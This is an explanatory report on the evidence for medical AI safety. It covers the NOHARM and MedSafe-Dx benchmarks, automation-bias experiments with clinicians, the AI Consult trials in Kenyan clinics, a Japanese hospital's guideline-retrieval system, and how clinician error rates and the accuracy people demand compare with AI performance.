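Rankings can also go out of date as developers submit new systems. ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, describes the process in its software repository, *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. A developer provides access to a system, software runs the cases, and the team reviews the results by hand before publishing them. Medscape has since announced strong results on "NOHARM v2" in a press release. Medscape's tool was not one of the four in the July paper, so a hospital would need to find the result on the leaderboard before relying on it.

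The repository also includes the exact prompt and a sample case. The companies in the July test received no further information about the cases and had no opportunity to tune their systems to them. However, the December paper had already published the scoring principles, so a developer could have made its system's answers more complete to score better on the benchmark. That might also benefit patients, but it would make the scores a less reliable guide to performance on other kinds of questions.

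### A benchmark that penalises false alarms

A model can avoid omissions by recommending every test and referring every patient. NOHARM discourages this by scoring precision and penalizing length, but another benchmark measures it more directly.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives a model a summary of a patient who has come to a general practitioner, and the model must judge whether the patient needs prompt attention. Of the 900 synthetic patients, 640 count as serious, either because of their condition or because a rule flags their symptoms, and 260 have benign conditions. The score reflects both missed serious cases and unnecessary alarms, so a model cannot do well by flagging everyone.

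Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of 20 models, 73.5 out of 100, but Cortico, which builds clinical software, says the next four were too close to separate. The benchmark's labels come from the general severity of each disease. No clinician judged how urgently each patient needed care, so a mild episode of a serious disease could be mislabeled. The benchmark tests only whether a model warns that a patient needs urgent care, not what treatment it recommends or whether access to guidelines would help.

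### What "potential for harm" leaves out

A severity rating describes how badly an answer could harm the patient, without estimating how likely that harm is. Most people with iron-deficiency anaemia do not have bowel cancer, so an answer that doesn't suggest checking for it would usually cause no severe harm. Experts could still reasonably rate the omission as severe because a few of these patients do have the cancer.

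The severity rating also assumes that nobody corrects the error. A doctor who reads only about iron tablets may already have arranged a colonoscopy, or may think of it at the next visit, and then the omission leaves the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never asked. Recommending the wrong drug can lead a doctor away from the right treatment, so two errors with the same rating can carry quite different risks in practice. An omission can still do harm, however, if a long and confident answer persuades the doctor that nothing is missing.

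A hospital cannot multiply 2.9% by its number of consultations to predict how many patients will come to harm. Wu and colleagues say their figures describe the selected cases "rather than real-world clinical event rates". Most of the cases were puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so the rates may differ for inpatients or routine visits. The experts also rated only medical harm to the patient, not the cost of unnecessary tests or the delays those tests cause for other people.

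## Trials with clinicians and studies of systems in use

A clinician usually reads a model's answer before it affects a patient, and may reject bad advice, follow it, or ignore good advice.

### Physicians with and without AI on the NOHARM cases

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study with 101 American physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two in each of three arms, so the researchers could compare the same physician's work across arms. This gave 606 plans. In the conventional arm, physicians could use internet search and reference works but no AI. In the AI-assisted arm, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. In the "any resource" arm, they could use whatever they liked, including commercial clinical tools that retrieve guidelines.

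The automated graders scored the physicians' plans with the same severity-weighted formula they used for the AI systems' plans. Physicians scored significantly higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm, but the gains were modest. Physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

Only 72 of the 101 physicians supplied with the chatbot sent it any messages, and those 72 averaged 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who used AI outscored those who didn't by more than the difference between arms, but they chose whether to use it, so they may have been more skilled or had easier cases. Physicians in the "any resource" arm also picked their own tools, so although only some tools were associated with better scores, this was not a fair test of any of them.

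Physicians also left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans, according to the chat transcripts. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The physicians and the model had evidently each thought of useful steps that the other missed.

The scores may overstate how much some of the missing steps matter, because many omissions in the benchmark concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide routinely without writing it down. The study scored written plans for reconstructed cases, so it cannot show whether any patient would have done better. Accepting every recommendation would have raised scores because GPT-5.4's advice on these cases was mostly sound, but a physician who did that in practice would not catch its errors.

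### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinician review is a safeguard that can fail. Researchers can measure its failure rate by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs of wounds whether moisture had softened the surrounding skin (maceration). The participants first worked alone and then with suggestions from an image-recognition program, some of which were wrong. Across 1,338 decisions, the odds of a correct judgement were ten times as high after a correct suggestion as after a wrong one. Someone who was right half the time after wrong suggestions would therefore be right about 91% of the time after correct ones. The program had no clear effect on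 overall accuracy, because the harm from wrong suggestions roughly cancelled out the benefit of correct ones.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) analysed 210 participants, who saw wrong suggestions on three of six images. Participants accepted about 39% of the wrong suggestions, with "not sure" counted as half an acceptance. The rate was 29% among those with certified training in wound care and 46% among the others. Participants who thought the program more useful also accepted more of its errors.

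Nobody had told the participants that the suggestions could be wrong, which probably raised the rate. The 39% also includes images that participants would have misjudged without any suggestion, so it overstates how often the program misled them. In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only correct initial judgements that participants changed because of wrong AI advice. They report a rate of 7%, and the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make automation bias more severe, because participants relied more heavily on the wrong advice and performed worse.

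*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
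|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A commercial product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would leave fewer errors to catch. But Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may become less likely to catch them, because they come to trust a system that is usually right.

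These three experiments used suggestions about images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of written advice in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

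Physicians given unaltered recommendations made the correct diagnosis their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians given some recommendations with planted errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that a course of this length doesn't reliably protect physicians from flawed advice.

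A link to a guideline can help a clinician quickly catch a wrong recommendation, but it may also make the recommendation look more trustworthy to someone who never opens the link. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger. Wu and colleagues note that users value citations, but they did not study users. A suitable test would give clinicians the same wrong advice with and without a citation, then record how many opened the source and how many changed their minds. Some citations should be to real studies that do not support the advice, like the one GPT-4o gave for its ibuprofen dose.

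### Feedback on care plans in Nigeria

Studies with planted errors show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but a system in use gives a mix of good and bad advice in unknown proportions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 660 patients saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and then revised the plan. The paper does not describe any guideline retrieval.

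A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which. The model's advice therefore never affected anyone's treatment, and the study could not measure patient outcomes. Unlike the raters in most reviews, however, the physician had met the patient.

The model made about 3.8 recommendations for change per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. To find out whether the workers followed the good ones, the team used GPT-5 to label each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's.

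| Effect on the health worker's plan | Recommendations per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

The health workers were almost as likely to follow advice that led away from the physician's plan as advice that led towards it. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. Still, if the health workers had been filtering the advice well, they should have followed advice that led towards the plan much more often than advice that led away from it.

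The health workers did not notice this themselves. They reported that the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients and contained an error for only 0.5%. In one case, the model advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. After the feedback, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Missing medications became less common by 2.5 points and missing care instructions by 2.2 points, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

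Academic physicians then reviewed the notes of 59 patients without meeting them and saw a much greater benefit. The table compares their ratings with the treating physicians' ratings for the same patients.

| Change in the share of plans with | Academic reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Potential for short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
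| Potential for long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

All three of the academic reviewers' figures are statistically significant, but none of the treating physicians' are. The sample is small, and the team chose patients whose plans had seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot, so these figures do not describe typical patients. The difference seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics placed more value on the extra treatment the model suggested. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known better what would help their own patients. Either way, a study that relies only on reviewers reading notes could report a benefit that the treating physicians would not see.

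### Whether the clinician's and the model's errors compound

A second opinion helps most when it is wrong in different cases from the first. Suppose a doctor would overlook an essential test in 20% of cases and a model would overlook it in 10%. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it in 2% of cases. If the model overlooks it only when the doctor does too, both will overlook it in 10%.

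According to Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026), a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. One reason to expect this is that models share some human weaknesses. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which models showed cognitive biases when making clinical recommendations, in many cases more strongly than practising doctors did.

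A model's advice also depends on what the clinician tells it. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health workers' descriptions of the patients with the physicians' descriptions and leaving the health workers' plans unchanged. Recommendations about laboratory tests that led towards the physician's plan rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that led away from it fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about drugs hardly changed. Gaps in the health workers' notes therefore caused some of the bad advice, but most of it remained when the notes were better.

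In the NOHARM study, by contrast, combining the physicians' plans with GPT-5.4's recommendations would have produced better plans than either alone. However, the physicians and the model both started from a complete written case. In a clinic, a symptom the doctor never asks about is missing from both the doctor's reasoning and the prompt. Studies with written cases exclude this kind of shared error, so they probably make a model's second opinion look more independent than it would be in practice.

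### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence from real care concerns AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the clinics were using an early version of the system.

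| Finding | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| The model hallucinated | 50 | 3.4% |
| The model made an actively harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes | 118 | 8.0% |
| The clinician changed nothing after the advice | 917 | 62% |

At least 65 of the 115 encounters with harmful advice involved no hallucination, and in most of the 115 the reviewers must have judged that the guidance followed local guidelines. An audit that checked only for fabrication or disagreement with guidelines would have missed much of the harmful advice.

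Despite the clinicians' review, 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, or about 58% assuming one per encounter. Some may have matched what the clinician already intended, in which case the advice failed to correct an error but did not cause it.

Penda had earlier audited 100 cases itself and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases had contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about 1 in 3,000. Either the two groups of reviewers applied different standards or the tool and its use had changed between the audits.

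Penda then rebuilt the tool. The new version uses GPT-4o, runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they can continue. The prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines, but the system doesn't search for passages that fit the patient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. The share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert on their first attempt fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that they were learning from it.

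In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the published figures, reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, so most of these errors had no effect that a patient would report soon afterwards. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. The reviewers also worked from written notes, and this method gave the more favourable results in Nigeria.

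### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult changed patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. The doctors who classified these events did not know whether a patient's clinician had used the tool.

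Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

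The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a smaller benefit that might still be worthwhile. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer, Njeri, who says that without the tool she would have missed a condition for which a child may need surgery. A few such cases among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would hardly affect the average.

Rare harms are equally hard to rule out. Independent reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with the tool causing up to about six such events per 10,000 patients, or roughly four a week at a network that sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require a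 trial of more than 100,000 patients.

Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but measures of what clinicians did gave less support. Correct antibiotic use did not differ significantly with the tool, and neither did the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

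Clinicians in the trial also often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved ignoring at least part of some good advice. Neither a more accurate model nor better documents would fix this problem.

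The system did not retrieve guidelines, so the trial provides little evidence about whether retrieval would change patient outcomes. The result also comes from GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

### A hospital system that searches guidelines

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has a system that searches clinical guidelines. Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*. It runs the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a single server inside the hospital's closed network. Its collection of 7,954 files includes guidelines on neurological disease and chest cancers, hospital manuals, and rules for medical fees.

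The developers wrote 180 questions about these documents and compared three ways of answering them.

| Access to documents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Ten chunks from one keyword search | 81.3% |
| The model searches and reads for itself, as often as it needs | 97.2% |

The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, but without the documents it could answer hardly any of these questions. This fits the earlier evidence that retrieval helps most with local or obscure information. Letting the model run its own searches helped mainly on questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every billing category with a stay above a certain length. On those, accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 16.7% for a single search. On questions that one passage could answer, a single search did about as well.

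The developers wrote the questions from documents in the collection, as in most of the guideline experiments, and software graded the answers. The platform has run on the hospital network since 14 September 2026, but these results measure only whether it finds the right information. Enda and colleagues plan to evaluate its effects on users and their work while they connect it to patients' records.

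## Human error rates and the accuracy people demand of AI

Clinicians miss diagnoses and prescribe wrong doses, so one proposal is to call a medical model safe enough when it errs no more often than they do. This standard is hard to apply because published human error rates differ more than tenfold depending on what researchers counted, and hardly any of them measure the same thing as a hallucination rate.

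### How often clinicians make mistakes

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) gives a widely cited estimate that 5.08% of American adults, or about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. It also estimates that about half of these errors could be harmful. The paper defines an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence.

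The 12 million figure is an extrapolation from three earlier studies. Two used software to search records for warning signs, such as an unusual return visit after a primary care appointment or an abnormal finding that nobody had followed up. The third examined consecutive lung cancer cases. In all three, reviewers confirmed the errors from patients' charts.

Healio (2014) gives some of the component figures. The lung cancer study found errors in 127 of 587 cases (21.64%), but few people get lung cancer, so this corresponds to only 0.013% of the population a year, or about one in 7,700 people. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is calculated for patients with the disease or for the general population. Colorectal cancer contributed another 0.007%, so nearly all of the 5.08% must come from the primary care study.

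*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) covered a sample of about 100 consultations from each of 21 general practices in England. Two general practitioners read each patient's notes separately, including at least nine months of later entries, and then discussed every case either had flagged. They agreed on a missed diagnostic opportunity in 4.3% of consultations and rated 37% of these as causing moderate to severe avoidable harm.

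Agreement between the separate reviews had a kappa of 0.63, but most of it was on consultations without a missed opportunity. A different counting rule would have produced a very different rate.

| Consultation counts as a missed opportunity if | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flagged it separately | 35 of 2,064 | 1.7% |
| Both agreed after discussion | 89 of 2,057 | 4.3% |
| Either reviewer flagged it separately | 207 of 2,064 | 10.0% |

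The best English figures for treatment errors come from *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (Avery, Serumaga and colleagues, 2013). Pharmacists reviewed 6,048 prescription items for 1,777 patients, and a panel decided which problems were errors. The panel found a prescribing or monitoring error in 4.9% of items and a severe error in 0.2% (11 items). Patient Safety Learning's *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice* summarises the same research and reports errors for one patient in eight.

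Avery and colleagues note that earlier studies of primary care had found errors in anywhere from under 1% to over 40% of prescribed items. The highest figure came from a Swedish study that counted a doctor's failure to record the reason for a drug as an error. In the Nairobi clinics that tested AI Consult, reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Patients and training differ between Kenya and England, and the reviewers' standards probably do too.

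In more recent hospital research, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports that 52 of 347 patients (15%) had at least one diagnostic error and that 43 of those 52 were harmed. The error rate in emergency departments is less certain. A US government report suggested that they may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that this estimate extrapolates from four small studies conducted outside the US.

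Human error rates also vary widely between doctors and between diseases, which a single rate doesn't show. *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)* found errors in 8.9% of trainee GPs' prescriptions, and cites a hospital study in which consultants made errors in 5.9% of theirs and second-year doctors in 10.9%. The share of cases that doctors miss ranges from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses, according to figures cited in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*.

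### Why a hallucination rate is not comparable

In the cardiology audit, an estimated 3.2% of the claims that the verifier accepted were wrong, while English GPs made errors in 4.9% of prescription items. Each answer contained about seven accepted claims, so the lower rate per claim does not mean that the model was safer.

Comparing error rates over different time periods can mislead in the same way. Singh and colleagues' 5.08% covers a whole year of outpatient care. If a model made an error in 5% of consultations, a patient who consulted it four times a year would have about a 19% chance of at least one error that year, assuming errors were independent.

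The two kinds of study also measure different kinds of error. A doctor who treats a 62-year-old's anaemia without looking for bowel cancer has missed a diagnostic opportunity, but the same advice from a model would not count as a hallucination. Many prescribing errors also have no equivalent in a model's advice. Of the 247 that Avery and colleagues found, 74 involved incomplete information on the prescription and only ten involved the wrong drug.

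Methods of detecting errors also differ. Claim audits compare every sentence with a guideline, while reviewers of human care have only what the clinician wrote down. If a doctor tells a patient something false and doesn't record it, reviewers cannot find it. However, they have the advantage of hindsight because they can see which patients came back with a serious illness.

Finally, a prescription has usually reached the patient, whereas a clinician may still correct a model's answer. A fair comparison would compare the model's advice after clinical review with the decision a clinician makes without that advice, as the trials with clinicians did. Alternatively, it would give people and models the same cases and score them the same way.

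### Junior doctors and a prostate screening system

*Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (Tung, 2025) compares a RAG system with five junior clinicians on 44 fictional cases written for the study. The cases concern the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. Guidelines give detailed advice about which men to test and how often, and the system searched the European and American ones. The clinicians answered the cases from memory and then again with any references they liked. The system answered every case five times, so each column of the table represents 220 answers.

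| Result | Guideline system | Juniors, from memory | Juniors, with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.5% | 62.3% | 74.1% |
| Test unnecessary or too soon | 2.3% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Test missed or too late | 2.3% | 18.2% | 10.9% |

The system's lead is large, but the comparison favoured it. An answer counted as correct if it followed either guideline, and the team had built the system to follow those guidelines. The system also included fixed rules, such as one that stopped it from recommending screening for men unlikely to live another ten years.

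The clinicians spent an average of 23 seconds per case from memory and 28 seconds with references. The two guidelines total 286 pages, so the clinicians probably barely opened them in the extra five seconds. The experiment is better evidence that junior clinicians stray from guidelines when hurried than that they cannot apply them. It also had no base model for comparison, so it cannot show how much retrieval contributed.

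The system's ten wrong answers came from two cases, which it got wrong in all five runs. In one, a fixed rule excluded a 72-year-old man from screening despite his strong risk factors. In the other, a 55-year-old man had a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The search had found the usual threshold of 3.0, but the model called his result "moderately elevated" and recommended an unnecessary repeat test. Because the repeated runs added no new cases, the system made two errors in 44 cases, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

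The clinicians' mistakes were more scattered than the system's. Kappa with references was 0.321 for the clinicians and 1 for the system. Asking the system five times would not correct any of its mistakes, but if five clinicians were each right 74.1% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time.

### Ten headache specialists

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experienced specialists, a harder test for AI. Ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200–300 words with citations, and three models answered the same ten questions from PubMed abstracts, not guidelines. Each specialist then scored answers to five of the other questions without knowing who had written them, giving 50 ratings for each type of author.

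| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet, made by Anthropic, did not differ significantly from the specialists on any measure. But ten questions provide only weak evidence that the two are equal, and the difference in usefulness was nearly significant. Raters preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 comparisons, while random picks would have given about 12 or 13. They valued doses, clinical judgement and well-chosen references, which are largely not measured by counting errors.

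The raters also scored the specialists' answers for hallucination, which is rarely done with people. They deducted a point for each flaw. Sonnet lost the fewest points for invented content, an average of 0.3 per answer, so the specialists must have lost at least that many. Some of their deductions may reflect disagreement between experts or an opinion stated without a reference, but the same is true of many statements that raters mark as hallucinations in a model's answer. Ten specialists writing carefully for their colleagues evidently did not meet a standard of zero hallucinations.

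The models' answers date from early 2025, so current models would probably do better. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that Microsoft's system had diagnosed cases more accurately than generalist physicians, with lower estimated testing costs. The peer-reviewed study it described was a simulation and tested diagnosis, not advice drawn from guidelines.

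### What Swedish physicians and the public would accept

People might not accept a model even if it matched clinicians. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire in spring 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency referral, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents saw the current human performance and stated how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

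In the chest pain example, a nurse correctly referred 84 of 100 patients with a true emergency. Physicians wanted the AI to refer 95, and the public wanted it to refer all 100. The nurse also referred 66 of 100 patients who did not need referral, while both groups wanted the AI to refer no more than 50. For sore throats and ECGs, both groups also demanded better accuracy than the human benchmark.

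These demands are easier to judge when stated as numbers of patients. Suppose 1,000 people call about chest pain and 50 of them have an emergency.

| Who decides | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 8 | 627 |
| An AI that just meets the physicians' standard | 2 or 3 | 475 |
| An AI that just meets the public's standard | 0 | 475 |

Either standard would improve care considerably. The public's standard is also impossible to verify, because even 300 emergencies in a row without a miss would show only that the miss rate was probably below 1%.

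Arvidsson and colleagues compared what respondents demanded of AI with the nurse's current performance, not with what respondents would want from a nurse, so these results do not establish a double standard for machines. People may think that missing 16 emergencies in 100 is too many, whether a nurse or an AI misses them. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, a study of scoring systems that do not use AI, cites a standard under which at most 1% of the patients told they need no referral are missed emergencies and no more than half of the non-emergencies are referred. In the example above, the nurse's miss rate on that measure would be 2.4%, and that of the physicians' ideal AI would be about 0.5%. The Swedish physicians therefore asked of AI roughly what earlier researchers had asked of chest pain triage in general.

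Meeting both demands at once is difficult. Rasmus Arvidsson explains in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could avoid every miss by declaring everyone sick, but would then be useless. One ECG program comes close to doing this. At a setting that caught 97.6% of heart attacks, it cleared only 14% of 5,031 patients, according to *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*. The published counts imply that it cleared about 17% of the patients who were not having a heart attack, while the Swedish respondents wanted at least 50% in the chest pain example. Combining the program with a blood test raised the share of all patients cleared to 33%.

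Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the members of the public sampled replied to the survey (roughly 225 and 155 people), and those who replied may have had stronger views about AI than those who didn't. Random sampling still makes the survey better evidence than a poll of volunteers.

### Other surveys of tolerated error

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing et al., 2023) describes a small Danish survey that did ask about people and machines separately. Staff at a Copenhagen radiology department had begun using an AI program to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and it misclassified its first patient. The survey, conducted at a morning meeting, then asked colleagues how often people and AI should each be allowed to be wrong. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

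This is more direct evidence of a double standard, though it comes from 44 people in one department. The researchers excluded a 45th, who would have allowed AI an error rate of 80%. Including that person would raise the average acceptable error rate for AI to about 8.4%, still below the 11.7% for people. The staff's standard was also stricter than either the program or human readers could meet. The program had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, and human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such images.

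Some specialists demand even greater accuracy. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that nearly every dermatologist would fail. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found no agreement on a minimum accuracy. Some people wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while some researchers distrusted any system that looked too accurate.

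People care about a physician's involvement as well as accuracy. Ploug and colleagues (2021) found that the Danish public's top priority was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an experiment in which 3,000 American adults repeatedly chose between two hypothetical visits. They were up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit if performance was at or above a specialist's level, and 18.4% more likely if a clinician was present. The rankings may differ because of the questions, since the American experiment had people weigh better performance against a clinician's presence and other features.

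People may also be growing more accepting of AI in medicine. *Var femte svensk kan låta AI ställa diagnosen* (Cavling, 2026) reports that one in five Swedes could accept a diagnosis from AI without a doctor. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a November survey in the United States in which patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI in care decisions, provided that humans keep oversight. However, comfort with AI is a poor guide to how much error people will tolerate, since the Swedish public wanted no missed emergencies at all, even though it may be warming to AI.

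### Should machines meet a stricter standard?

Opinion polls cannot settle whether a stricter standard for AI is justified, but a good reason for one is that a model's errors repeat. A thousand doctors who each misjudge 5% of their patients will mostly make different mistakes, while a single model with the same error rate may misjudge every patient of a certain kind in every hospital that uses it, as the prostate system did with its two cases. A patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere could get the same wrong answer from the same model.

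Repetition doesn't change the average number of errors, though, and once someone finds the fault, a single correction can fix it everywhere, whereas retraining a thousand doctors takes years. But a fault such as a shifted threshold, the most common hallucination in the cardiology audit, could go unnoticed for a long time. This risk seems a better argument for continuous auditing, and for strict limits on severe errors that recur, than for a lower overall error rate.

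Models also make mistakes that people don't expect. Lenskjold and colleagues think people would have reacted less strongly to the first failure in Copenhagen if a person had made it. In the headache study, reviewers noticed summaries wrongly presented as systematic reviews, an error they thought no human writer would make. Clinicians learn where tired colleagues make mistakes and check accordingly, but they have less experience of where a model fails. However, readers notice odd errors more easily than plausible ones, and people make plenty of plausible errors too.

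Questions of responsibility are harder to answer with an error rate. When a doctor makes a mistake, the patient knows whom to hold to account. When a model contributes, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame another. The Danish public wanted the physician to stay responsible, but legal pressure could weaken the physician's independence. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers have found such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who fears this has a reason to accept advice that looks wrong, which would weaken the protection human review is supposed to provide. A more accurate model would make such cases rarer but would not settle who is liable for them.

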